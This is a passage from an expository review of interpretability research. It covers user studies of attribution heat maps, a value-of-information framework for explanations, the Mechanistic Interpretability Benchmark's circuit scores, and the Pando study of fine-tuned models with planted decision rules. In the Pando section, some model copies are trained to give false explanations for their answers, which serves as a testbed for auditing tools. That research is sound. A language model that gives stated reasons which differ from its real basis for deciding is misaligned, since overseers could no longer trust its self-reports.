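| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

With 27 features, SHAP's 69.5% is 19.5 percentage points better than guessing, but participants with random charts also beat guessing by 10.2 points, more than half as much. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people chose the model with the smaller displayed error, despite instructions not to. This rule gives the right answer in six of the ten examples with 27 features and in five of the ten with 19.

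With 27 features, people who saw the ridge charts did worse than people who saw random numbers. This is also surprising, because the ridge charts came directly from the model being explained, with no approximation. The comparison is imperfect, though, because each group's charts described different models.

### What an explanation can add to a decision

Many later experiments also found little benefit. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies in which explanations didn't significantly improve decisions made with AI assistance. Such a result could mean that the explanations were bad or that no explanation could have helped. To tell which, Guo and colleagues propose calculating how much an explanation could have improved the decisions.

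Researchers first specify a decision: the available actions $a$, the unknown state of the world $s$, the payoff $u(a, s)$ and the information $V$ that the decision-maker has. The best achievable average payoff is then

$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s) \mid V = v\bigr]\Bigr].$$

An ideal decision-maker observes $v$, works out how likely each state is, and takes the best action. The value of the information is $R_V$ minus the best payoff without it.

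One of their examples is a doctor deciding whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise, and doing nothing is worth 0.5. If 40% of patients have the disease and the doctor has no other information, a biopsy is worth 0.4 on average, so the doctor should do nothing and get 0.5.

Now suppose that half of all X-rays show a faint shadow. Of the patients with a shadow, 70% have the disease, compared with 10% of those without. A doctor who notices every shadow biopsies exactly the patients who have one, and the average payoff is $0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.6$.

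Adding a heat map that highlights the shadow leaves the best achievable payoff at 0.6. The program computed the heat map from the X-ray and the model's prediction, so the heat map can't add any information about the disease to what they already contain. Guo and colleagues prove that this is true of every explanation computed from the input and the prediction.

Explanations can still help people who don't make full use of the input. Suppose the doctor notices only half of the shadows and so performs biopsies on a quarter of all patients. The average payoff is $0.25 \times 0.7 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.55$. If the heat map helps the doctor notice 80% of the shadows, the payoff rises to 0.58.

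| Value | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Theoretic*: the most the X-ray can add to a decision made without it | 0.60 − 0.50 | 0.10 |
| *Human-complementary*: the most anything in the X-ray can add to the doctor's own decisions | 0.60 − 0.55 | 0.05 |
| *Behavioural*: what the heat map did add | 0.58 − 0.55 | 0.03 |

A gain of 0.03 is 60% of what was possible, even though it looks small. In the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman advises researchers to calculate the first two values before they test an explanation on people, and to find another task if either is close to zero.

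The proof that an ideal decision-maker gains nothing doesn't apply when the model itself is what's unknown. The same framework can then even be used to choose between definitions of attribution. Suppose an auditor sees only the attribution for the input $(1,1)$ in the copied-feature example, and scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The two possible answers are equally likely beforehand.

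| The auditor's question | No attribution | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model return $x_1$ or $x_2$, given that they are copies? | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Is $x_2$ a copy of $x_1$ or independent of it, given that the model returns $x_1$? | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

For the first question, only the marginal credits differ between the two models, as the first section showed. For the second, the marginal credits are $(0.5, 0)$ whether $x_2$ is a copy or independent, but the conditional credits are $(0.25, 0.25)$ if it is a copy and $(0.5, 0)$ if it is independent. An auditor looking for a forbidden feature in the formula should therefore use the marginal definition, and one looking for a proxy should use the conditional definition.

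Guo and colleagues applied their method to two published experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Heat maps from LIME raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed their accuracy by −2 to +1 percentage points. Most of these explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions reflected.

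The experiment with hotel reviews also included a placebo, heat maps that highlighted words at random. These raised accuracy by 7 points, with a 95% interval from 3 to 10. The interval for LIME was 7 to 13. Most of LIME's benefit may therefore have had nothing to do with which words it highlighted.

An explanation can also contain information that its users fail to extract. Guo and colleagues trained one network with toxic comments and another without them, and asked a language model, standing in for a person, to tell which was which. A list of the three most important internal features contained nearly all the information needed, but raised the language model's accuracy by only 2 percentage points.

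### Do more accurate explanations help more?

Colin and colleagues compared existing methods, whose heat maps differ in both appearance and accuracy. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied only accuracy.

Each generated curve had 200 time points of random fluctuations, with an added peak (class A) or valley (class B) that covered 30 points. The fluctuations produced peaks and valleys of similar size, so people couldn't easily find the added one by eye. A heat map highlighted its location. Participants had to predict whether "the AI" would answer A or B, although there was no trained model and the added peak or valley always determined the class.

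To make the heat maps less accurate, Baer and colleagues shifted the highlighted region sideways until it overlapped the true region by 85%, 70% or 55%. The colours and the amount of noise stayed the same. Participants kept the heat maps during the test. The heat maps couldn't reveal the answer, as they might have in Colin and colleagues' experiment, because the location of the peak or valley was unrelated to the class.

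The 200 participants had at least a bachelor's degree and lived in the UK or the US. Baer and colleagues randomly assigned each one to one level of overlap. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants completed 20 test trials without feedback and described the rule they thought the AI used. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Overlap | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Described the rule correctly |
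|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

Baer and colleagues had chosen five comparisons before collecting the data. Cohen's $d$ is the difference divided by the typical spread among participants:

| Comparison | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) | Cohen's $d$ |
|---|---|---|
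| 85% against 100% | −6.6 (−14.8 to 1.7) | −0.31 |
| 70% against 100% | −14.6 (−22.2 to −7.0) | −0.76 |
| 55% against 100% | −16.5 (−24.0 to −9.0) | −0.87 |
| 70% against 85% | −8.1 (−14.2 to −1.9) | −0.51 |
| 55% against 70% | −1.9 (−7.0 to 3.2) | −0.15 |

Less accurate heat maps made people worse at predicting the answers, but most of the loss had already occurred at 70% overlap. Lowering the overlap to 55% made little further difference, and the data rule out a further loss of 10 points or more. The comparison between 85% and 100% is inconclusive, which matters because real attribution methods could plausibly differ by this much. Baer and colleagues add that nobody knows where existing methods fall on this scale, since that depends on how one measures accuracy.

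The averages don't show how much participants differed. With perfect heat maps, 23 of the 51 got at least 80% of the answers right, while many others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody got more than 75% right. An accurate heat map therefore seems to have been necessary, but not sufficient, for doing well on this task.

Some participants also predicted the answers well without seeming to know the rule. Of the 23 high scorers with perfect heat maps, 12 described the rule correctly, nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some may have understood the rule without being able to put it into words.

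Participants' impressions did not reliably reflect their accuracy. At 55% overlap, 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% at full overlap. Their ratings correlated with their accuracy only when the heat maps were perfect, and then only weakly to moderately (0.28 to 0.43).

Every group saw some kind of heat map, so the experiment can't show whether an inaccurate one is worse than none. It also tested only one kind of error, a sideways shift. Since the designers chose the region that determined the class, nobody could dispute which region the heat map should highlight. The results are a reason to care about accuracy once people agree how to define it, but they don't support any particular definition.

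### How researchers check explanations now

Experiments with people remain rare in machine learning. For *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences. According to its answers, 11% of the papers included a user study, 77% proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, and 11% formally defined what they were trying to achieve.

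The researchers checked only 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22. If the model wrongly answered "yes" even one time in ten, most of the reported formal definitions might not exist. The survey also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

Moshkovitz and colleagues then surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. When asked about difficulties, 44.1% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. About half had chosen a method because it was easy to implement, and 29.4% because rigorous research supported it. To check whether explanations were correct, 44.1% compared them with expert knowledge. This comparison can't reveal a model that reaches its answers in a way no expert would. Still, 76.5% said the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and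 colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that people sometimes like explanations they misunderstand.

They want researchers to put definitions and evaluation ahead of new methods, and they answer three objections:

- *The field is too young for foundations, since many existing methods are broken.* They reply that foundations need not be theorems about existing methods. Clear goals and tests would also apply to methods nobody has invented yet.
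- *New methods bring quicker practical benefits.* They accept this in the short run, but expect well-founded principles to save more effort than a series of small improvements.
- *Theory can follow practice, as it did in deep learning.* They reply that deep learning had a clear sign of progress, because predictions kept getting more accurate. Explainability has no such sign.

The third reply is the most convincing because it rests on the difference that makes competitions much easier to run for prediction than for attribution.

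### When a false explanation helps

Results from one task may not carry over to another. The plain gradient was among the best methods for leaves and among the worst for wolves and huskies. SHAP did best when there were 27 features, but when there were 19 it did worse than both kinds of linear regression. In Dinu and colleagues' experiment, which listing participants saw mattered more than almost anything else. All these participants were also volunteers recruited online, so the results may not apply to radiologists or loan officers.

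Supporters accept that no method is best for every task. According to *Explanation from Specification*, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each method. They hoped that a few properties of the tasks and methods would explain most of the entries, so that researchers could predict the missing ones. Filling in the table can be cheap when the work doesn't require experts, whose time costs far more. Colin and colleagues paid about $50 to test one method on one set of images.

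When the payoff is uncertain, Guo and colleagues also suggest calculating an explanation's value for a whole class of payoffs and checking whether it beats the alternatives under all of them. Sometimes no explanation does, as in the auditor's example, where each definition is perfect for one question and useless for the other.

A more serious objection is that false explanations can improve decisions. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and an unaided person 70% of the time. Any display that persuades people to always follow the model raises their accuracy to 90%, even if it describes the model falsely. Such persuasion is realistic, since Baer and colleagues cite several studies in which even incorrect explanations increased trust.

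A placebo group reveals this problem if random explanations are equally persuasive, but it can't show that an explanation is false if the explanation contains useful information about something else. For example, the network mentioned earlier recognises cancer by a timestamp on the X-ray. A heat map that highlighted tumours instead would help doctors find them and easily beat random heat maps, but it would be wrong about what the network uses.

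Guo and colleagues could reply that the heat map succeeded if its purpose was to find tumours. They regard faithfulness as neither necessary nor sufficient for improving people's understanding. A hospital that wants to know whether the network will work on images without timestamps faces a different decision, and the same heat map would do badly in a test of it. This is a good reply, but it works only if somebody thinks of the second decision before relying on the heat map.

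Moshkovitz and colleagues are more cautious and treat faithfulness as usually necessary but not sufficient. They would keep automated scores but check, for each task, that explanations with better scores help people do that task better.

Explanations can also be valuable because they change what people want. A reader of Hullman's blog post imagined a loan officer who learns that an AI system rejected an applicant because trans people have less job security. The officer might grant the loan anyway, out of fairness. Hullman agreed that a full account of explanations should cover cases like this, where the specified payoff may be wrong. If the payoff counts only repaid loans, the explanation could be scored as harmful because it led the officer to question that payoff.

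## Whether a public competition can choose between definitions: the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers who study how language models work internally already have a public competition for attribution methods. Aaron Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in April 2025, and BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, built a competition on it later that year. MIB has the parts of a common task: fixed data, agreed scores, private test sets and public leaderboards. The rules on BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* page limit entrants to two submissions a week, which makes it hard to tune a method to the private test sets by trial and error.

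The competition was small. Three teams entered eight methods for locating circuits, and one team entered two methods for locating causal variables (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

### Circuits and activation patching

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that supposedly carries out a given task. The components are typically attention heads and MLP layers (blocks of ordinary neurons). The connections, called *edges*, carry one component's output to another.

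Suppose a network is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and continues with "Mary". An experimenter can test a proposed circuit by replacing the activity of everything outside it. *Activation patching*, the method in the first section's attention-head example, takes the replacement from a *counterfactual input*, such as the same sentence with the names swapped. If the network still favours "Mary" as strongly as before, the circuit can do the task without the rest of the network. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) calls a circuit faithful if removing every edge outside it leaves the model's behaviour on the task unchanged.

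The choice of counterfactual affects which components belong in the circuit. Some components may detect that a person's name should come next. If they are equally active on the original and counterfactual prompts, patching them changes nothing, and the circuit can leave them out. If the counterfactual were a sentence about the weather, patching the same components could ruin the answer, and the circuit would have to include them. Mueller and colleagues accept this and note that the counterfactual input and the metric define the task. MIB fixes one counterfactual for every prompt. This makes the comparison consistent, but it also determines what counts as "absent" for a component, as a baseline does for an input feature.

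MIB uses four models, from GPT-2 Small with 117 million parameters to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. Besides the naming task, the circuit track includes arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions.

Patching every edge separately requires running the network once per edge. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) instead estimates all the effects from gradients, and EAP-IG uses integrated gradients, the path method from the section on axioms. A selection procedure then builds the circuit from the edges with the best scores.

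### One word, two scores

MIB measures faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for the answer that would be right for the counterfactual. $N$ is the whole network, $C$ is the network with everything outside the circuit patched, and $\varnothing$ is the network with everything patched. A circuit that preserves the whole network's score difference has $f = 1$. The metric doesn't measure the scores of any other words, so a circuit that made "banana" the most likely continuation could still reach 1 if it scored Mary above John by the same margin as the whole network.

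Entrants supply circuits of nine sizes, containing at most 0.1% to 50% of the network, or a score for every edge from which the organisers build the circuits. If $C_k$ is the circuit with a fraction $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \bigl|1 - f(C_k)\bigr|\,dk.$$

The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The *circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better.

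Mueller and colleagues introduced two scores, CPR and CMD, because researchers had used "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some wanted to find the components that help the model get the right answer. Others wanted a circuit that behaves like the whole model, including the parts that push it toward wrong answers. Arad and colleagues suggest CPR for the first goal and CMD for explaining the full algorithm, including any undesirable behaviour.

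A network with three components shows how the goals conflict. Suppose it prefers Mary by 5 points, and John by 5 points when everything is patched, so $m(N) = 5$ and $m(\varnothing) = -5$. Restoring component A moves the preference 12 points towards Mary, B moves it 3 points towards Mary, and C moves it 5 points towards John. Circuits that add the components in order of helpfulness differ from circuits that add them in order of absolute effect:

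| Number of components kept | $f$, most helpful first (A, B, C) | $f$, largest effect first (A, C, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average $f$ (CPR) | 1.23 | 0.97 |
| Average distance from 1 (CMD) | 0.23 | 0.17 |

The first ordering scores better on CPR, and the second scores better on CMD. Both use the exact effects, so neither contains an estimation error. Components like C also exist in real networks. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, mention attention heads in GPT-2 that work against the correct name.

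The disagreement comes entirely from circuits that overshoot, meaning that they prefer the right answer more strongly than the full model does. Let $o$ be the area by which the curve rises above 1 and $u$ the area by which it falls short. Then

$$\mathrm{CPR} = 1 + o - u, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = o + u.$$

If no circuit overshoots, CMD equals 1 − CPR and the two scores always give the same ranking. But the overshoot can be large. In Nikankin and colleagues' tests, the standard method reached a CPR of 5.6 for Gemma-2 on the naming task, so its circuits averaged more than five times the full model's faithfulness score. These circuits describe the model poorly, even though they do the task well.

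Both scores also give equal weight to equal ranges of circuit size. Circuits with less than 1% of the edges therefore get only 1% of the weight, although a person would have the best chance of understanding them. Somebody who wanted small circuits could reasonably weight the sizes differently and might get a different ranking.

### Were the same circuits scored?

The competition seems to contain a striking reversal of this kind. On multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1, Nikankin and colleagues' entry beat EAP on one score and lost badly on the other:

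| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Integer-programming entry | 1.22 | 0.45 |

The entry by Nikankin and colleagues starts from EAP-IG scores and tries to choose a better set of edges. The usual procedure works backwards from the output and adds the best edge it finds at each step. They instead use *integer programming* to find the connected set of edges with the highest total score. They combine this with *bootstrapping*, which recalculates the scores on resampled data and drops edges whose effect isn't consistently positive or negative. They also reserve a minimum share of the circuit for edges with positive scores.

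The two scores would show a conflict between definitions only if they described the same circuits, and they almost certainly don't. Nikankin and colleagues used the minimum share of positive edges for CMD and bootstrapping for CPR, because each choice worked best on its score. They also explain that MIB's own code ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD, as in the three-component example.

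The results confirm that this happened to other methods. If both scores come from the same circuits, the formulas above imply that CMD must be at least the distance between CPR and 1. For EAP-IG on GPT-2's naming task, Arad and colleagues report a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03, but circuits with that CPR would have a CMD of at least 0.85. Each row of the leaderboard therefore describes a procedure that can produce two different explanations of the same behaviour, one for each score.

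For the Llama result, the inequality allows a single set of circuits, since 0.45 is more than 0.22. But several less interesting explanations are available:

- *Few questions.* Each multiple-choice test set has only 50 questions.
- *Different questions.* Arad and colleagues label all the results as private-set results. But their EAP-IG baseline has CPR scores of 1.85, 1.63 and 1.16 on the three pairs of model and task that every team had to enter. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, give exactly these numbers for the public set, and 1.89, 1.73 and 1.15 for the private set. The EAP scores in the comparison probably come from the public set too.
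- *A badly chosen setting.* The entry's CMD was at most 0.08 on the eight other pairs of model and task it covered. Nikankin and colleagues don't describe their Llama runs. In their tests on Qwen-2.5, though, adding bootstrapping to the standard procedure raised CMD on multiple-choice questions from 0.14 to 0.33. If somebody used bootstrapped scores for Llama's CMD by mistake, a result of 0.45 would be unsurprising.

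This reversal is therefore weak evidence that the two definitions disagree about a given circuit, although the three-component example shows that they can. To find out how often they disagree in real networks, the organisers would need to calculate both scores for every submitted circuit.

The mixed test sets also affect the ensemble entry by Mondorf and colleagues, which averages the edge scores of four methods. On the private set, its average CPR was 1.83, compared with 1.59 for the EAP-IG baseline, and both had an average CMD of 0.03. The ensemble was clearly better than the baseline at finding circuits that do the task well, but not at finding circuits that behave like the model. One reason may be that the team tuned one of its four methods by minimising CMD − CPR. CPR varied by tenths between methods and CMD mostly by hundredths, so CPR dominated the choice.

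### A network with a known circuit

MIB includes a check that doesn't depend on CPR or CMD. *InterpBench* provides small networks trained to use a circuit chosen in advance. On one of these networks, MIB measures how well a method's scores separate the edges in the known circuit from the other edges. A perfect separation gets 1, and a random ranking should get about 0.5.

| Method and replacement | InterpBench (higher is better) | CMD on GPT-2's naming task (lower is better) |
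|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| EAP, average activity | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP, counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG over inputs, counterfactual | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG over activations, counterfactual | 0.81 | 0.03 |

EAP can estimate the effect of replacing an edge's activity either with its average over many prompts or with its value on the counterfactual input. Using the average worked slightly better on InterpBench and much worse on GPT-2. Higher scores are better on InterpBench, although its results appear in a table of CMD scores, where lower is better.

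The known circuit is not enough to refute the counterfactual definition. The gap of 0.05 comes from one network, and the best result on that network, 0.81, came from a method that uses counterfactuals. The two columns also measure different things on different models.

The much larger gap on GPT-2 can be explained without assuming that average activity is a bad replacement. When the organisers calculate CMD, they patch everything outside the circuit with counterfactual activity, whichever replacement the method used to choose its edges. This gives EAP with counterfactuals an advantage over EAP with averages, just as scoring against conditional reference values puts exact marginal Shapley values at a disadvantage. On InterpBench, the list of correct edges is the same for both versions, so neither has this advantage.

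An easy way to test this explanation is to score the same GPT-2 circuits again while patching everything outside them with average activity. If EAP with averages then won, the choice of replacement would explain the reversal. If it still lost, the averages probably give poor estimates. Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders had already argued in 2024 that faithfulness metrics for circuits are not robust, because the scores change with details of how the experimenter removes components.

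### When approximations beat the exact calculation

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* describes the effects measured by activation patching as "the ground truth that EAP and EAP-IG scores aim to approximate". For small models, MIB also includes the exact effects. If a contest measured how well methods estimate this quantity, the exact calculation could never lose. Here are the CPR scores for the three cases that include it:

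| Model and task | Exact patching | EAP | EAP-IG over inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, naming | 2.30 | 1.20 | 1.85 |
| Qwen-2.5, naming | 1.21 | 0.26 | 1.63 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.16 |

EAP-IG beat exact patching, which it approximates, in two of the three cases. This is possible because exact patching changes one edge in an otherwise intact network, while CPR is measured by patching all the edges outside a circuit together. When two edges can substitute for each other, patching either one alone has no effect, so exact patching scores both as zero and may leave both out of the circuit. Integrated gradients can give each edge half the credit, as the Shapley value did for the loan applicant with two sufficient reasons for refusal. Those scores are wrong about the effect of patching a single edge, but they lead to a better circuit.

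Nikankin and colleagues had a related problem. They used integer programming to choose sets of edges with much higher total scores than the usual procedure found, but the resulting circuits were hardly more faithful. On the public test sets, integer programming improved CMD in four of six cases, by at most 0.003. They suspect that the edge scores are still far from the "ground truth" importance of each edge. It's also possible that no set of edge scores could predict the effect of every removal, as in the lending example. In that case, a better estimator of single-edge effects wouldn't help.

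### Locating causal variables

The second track starts from a hypothesis about how the model does a task. A person who adds 13 and 25 adds the final digits, carries a one if necessary, and then adds the first digits. The hypothesis could be, for example, that the network also represents the carried one somewhere.

An entrant submits a *featurizer*, a reversible function that rewrites a vector of the network's activity as a list of features, and says which features represent the variable. To test this claim, the experimenter runs the network on 13 + 25, where nothing is carried, but replaces those features with their values from 17 + 25, where a one is carried. If the claim is correct, the answer should change from 38 to 48. The score is the percentage of cases in which the network gives the predicted answer.

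*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) uses such pairs of prompts to learn a rotation of the activity vector that puts the variable in a few directions. *Sparse autoencoders* are networks that learn to describe activity as a combination of a few features from a long list, without using information about any variable. The table shows results for Llama-3.1, averaged over layers. In the first three columns, the variable is a fact about a city.

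| Method | Continent | Country | Language | Carried one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole vector | 53 | 47 | 47 | 35 |
| Choose among single neurons | 68 | 53 | 58 | 47 |
| Choose among sparse autoencoder features | 64 | 50 | 55 | 38 |
| DAS | 75 | 58 | 63 | 54 |
| Competition entry, orthogonal | 84 | 70 | 72 | 53 |
| Competition entry, non-linear | 83 | 70 | 72 | – |

Sparse autoencoder features did no better than single neurons. This was one of MIB's most discussed findings because researchers had built the autoencoders to provide more meaningful units than neurons. DAS did better than both, but it had the advantage of learning from examples of the variable in question.

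The competition entries extended DAS with non-linear functions during training. They scored considerably higher on the facts about cities, but not on the carried 1. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible featurizer can find almost any variable, even one the network doesn't use, because the featurizer may do the computing. They ask for further checks before anyone treats the new scores as evidence about the model. The contest can't supply those checks, because how much a featurizer may compute is part of the definition of a model containing a variable. Allowing only rotations would exclude some entries and might also exclude variables that the network stores non-linearly.

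Low scores are ambiguous as well. DAS scores only 54% on the carried one, perhaps because it searches badly or perhaps because Llama adds numbers some other way. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2025) describes language models as solving arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". If Llama does these sums that way, even the best possible method shouldn't score 100%.

### What the contest decided

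The organisers have a good case that MIB measures real progress. Before MIB, researchers often tested circuit methods on different tasks with different ablations, and could make a new method look best by choosing favourable conditions. On the naming task with Qwen-2.5, a random ranking has a CMD of 0.72, EAP has 0.15 and EAP-IG has 0.02. EAP and EAP-IG use the same counterfactuals here and approximate the same effects, so comparing them is fair. In Mueller and colleagues' comparison, attribution methods of this kind and methods that learn which components to keep did best at locating circuits.

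EAP-IG over inputs had a higher CPR than EAP on all eleven pairs of model and task, but on CMD it did better on four, tied on four and did worse on three. The evidence for EAP-IG is therefore strong if the goal is to find circuits that perform well, and much weaker if the goal is to find ones that imitate the model. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear winner" and that the best method seems to depend on the metric.

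Researchers can therefore use MIB to choose a method after they have chosen a score, but not to choose the score. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses CMD to test a method called RelP on Llama-3.1. Compared with the results in the original MIB study, RelP had the best score on three of five tasks and the second-best on the other two. This is good evidence that RelP finds circuits that match the model under counterfactual patching, but it doesn't show how RelP would rank on CPR.

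The baselines have also been hard to reproduce. For the standard method on GPT-2's naming task, Nikankin and colleagues calculated a CPR of 2.49 on the public set, compared with 1.85 in the organisers' table. Their own improvement was only 0.02. Mondorf and colleagues also couldn't reproduce the public baselines exactly. Small differences on the leaderboard may therefore reflect differences between programs, which the organisers could fix without changing any definition.

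### More than one faithful circuit

A perfect score would still not identify a unique circuit. Suppose two attention heads, A and B, can each produce the model's full preference for Mary, and having both active adds nothing. The circuit with only A and the circuit with only B both have $f = 1$. They also have the same size, CPR and CMD, and more test prompts wouldn't separate them, so faithfulness doesn't make the circuit *identifiable* in the statistical sense.

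Joshi and colleagues' warning about alternative routes suggests that this situation is realistic. It means two methods can tie for first place on the leaderboard while selecting entirely different components.

An additional test could break the tie. Patching A alone leaves the preference for Mary intact, because B is still there, and only patching both removes it. A rule that requires the rest of the network to fail without the circuit would therefore accept only the circuit that contains both heads. An engineer who wants to remove the behaviour would need that circuit, but one who wants the smallest set of parts that can do the task would prefer either head on its own.

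## Whether results from models trained to follow a known rule carry over to ordinary models

Two circuits can tie on MIB partly because nobody knows in advance how an ordinary language model does its tasks. Some researchers therefore train a language model to follow a rule they choose, then check whether interpretability tools can recover that rule. They call such a model a *model organism*, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

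Training a model to follow a known rule lets researchers be certain about one thing its answers depend on. But this training may also make the model different from ordinary models, which learn their behaviour without a planted rule. Researchers disagree about how much this matters.

### Hidden decision trees

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, to answer yes-or-no questions about cases described by ten fields. In one of three scenarios, the fields are a car's brand, colour, price and so on, and the question is whether to buy it. Each copy was trained to follow its own randomly drawn decision tree. A tree of depth 1 uses one field (for example, buy the car if it is second-hand), and a tree of depth 4 uses four. The researchers kept only copies that agreed with their tree on more than 95% of test cases.

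If an auditor can learn a model's rule just by asking the model, a tool that seems to reveal the rule may add nothing. To control for this, they trained a third of the copies in each of three ways:

- *Faithful explanations.* The copy follows its answer with the true reason, such as "yes, because logging = Off".
- *No explanations.* The copy learns only to answer yes or no.
- *False explanations.* The copy gives reasons from a second tree, which has no fields in common with the first.

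Suppose an auditor has some example decisions $D$ and the model's explanation $V$, and has to predict its decision $Y$ on a new input $X$. Let $\mathrm{Acc}^\star$ be the best achievable accuracy. Zhong and colleagues prove that adding a tool's output $W$ improves it by at most

$$\mathrm{Acc}^\star(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}^\star(D,V) \leq \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)},$$

where $I$ is the information that $W$ adds about $Y$. If a faithful explanation already states the whole rule, $I$ is zero and no tool can help. But a hundredth of a bit of extra information would already permit a gain of nearly six percentage points.

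Automated agents acted as the auditors. For each copy, an agent went through these steps:

1. Receive the copy's answers to ten random questions and, in most conditions, the output of one tool on the same questions.
2. Have GPT-5.1 write down the rule that seems to explain the answers.
3. Have GPT-4.1 apply this rule to 90 other questions.

The score is the percentage of predictions that match the copy's answers. Two of the tools, the plain gradient and RelP, are attribution methods. The plain gradient measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in each word's numerical representation and sums this over the words in each field. RelP does the same but changes the rules for passing credit backwards through the network. The *logit lens* translates the activity at each layer directly into words, and *circuit tracing* draws a graph of the internal features that lead to the answer.

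| What the agent received besides the ten answers | No explanations | Faithful | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| the copy's own explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| plain gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| words most similar to the internal activity | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
| sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
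| circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the explanations were faithful, reading them worked better than any tool. RelP scored 3.7 to 6.4 points higher than the ten answers alone, and the plain gradient scored 2.6 to 2.9 points higher. No other tool gained more than half a point. The 90% intervals extend about two points either side, but every agent worked on the same copies and questions, so the comparisons are probably more precise than that.

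RelP's advantage over the baseline was largest when information was scarce. For the copies without faithful explanations, it was about 10 points with three example answers instead of ten. With ten answers and trees of depth 4, RelP reached 60.8% and the baseline 57.2%, neither far above guessing.

Zhong and colleagues also tried a simple program that doesn't look inside the model. It draws 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten answers, and takes a vote among the rest. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions, about the same as the plain gradient. Someone who knew that the rule was a shallow tree could therefore have got much of what the gradient added from the ten answers, but an auditor of an ordinary model wouldn't have that knowledge.

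The gradient methods had a clearer lead at finding the right fields. Zhong and colleagues scored each agent's written rule by F1, which combines the share of named fields that were correct with the share of correct fields that were named. For copies without explanations, RelP scored 78.4, the plain gradient 73.6, the voting program 68.0 and the baseline 61.6. Much of this lead disappeared when the agents made predictions, because knowing the fields doesn't reveal the thresholds, such as the price above which the answer changes.

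### What the tools responded to

To find out why most tools failed, Zhong and colleagues converted each tool's output into a score for every field and asked what made the scores vary. Some variation comes from which field it is, for example if price always scores higher than brand. Some comes from the field's value. An auditor wants scores that vary with whether the copy's tree uses the field. For the five car fields with two possible values, the three sources explained these shares of the variance:

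| Method | Which field it is | Its value | Whether the tree uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| plain gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| sparse autoencoder, most active features | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| sparse autoencoder, most distinctive features | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| sparse autoencoder, features ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

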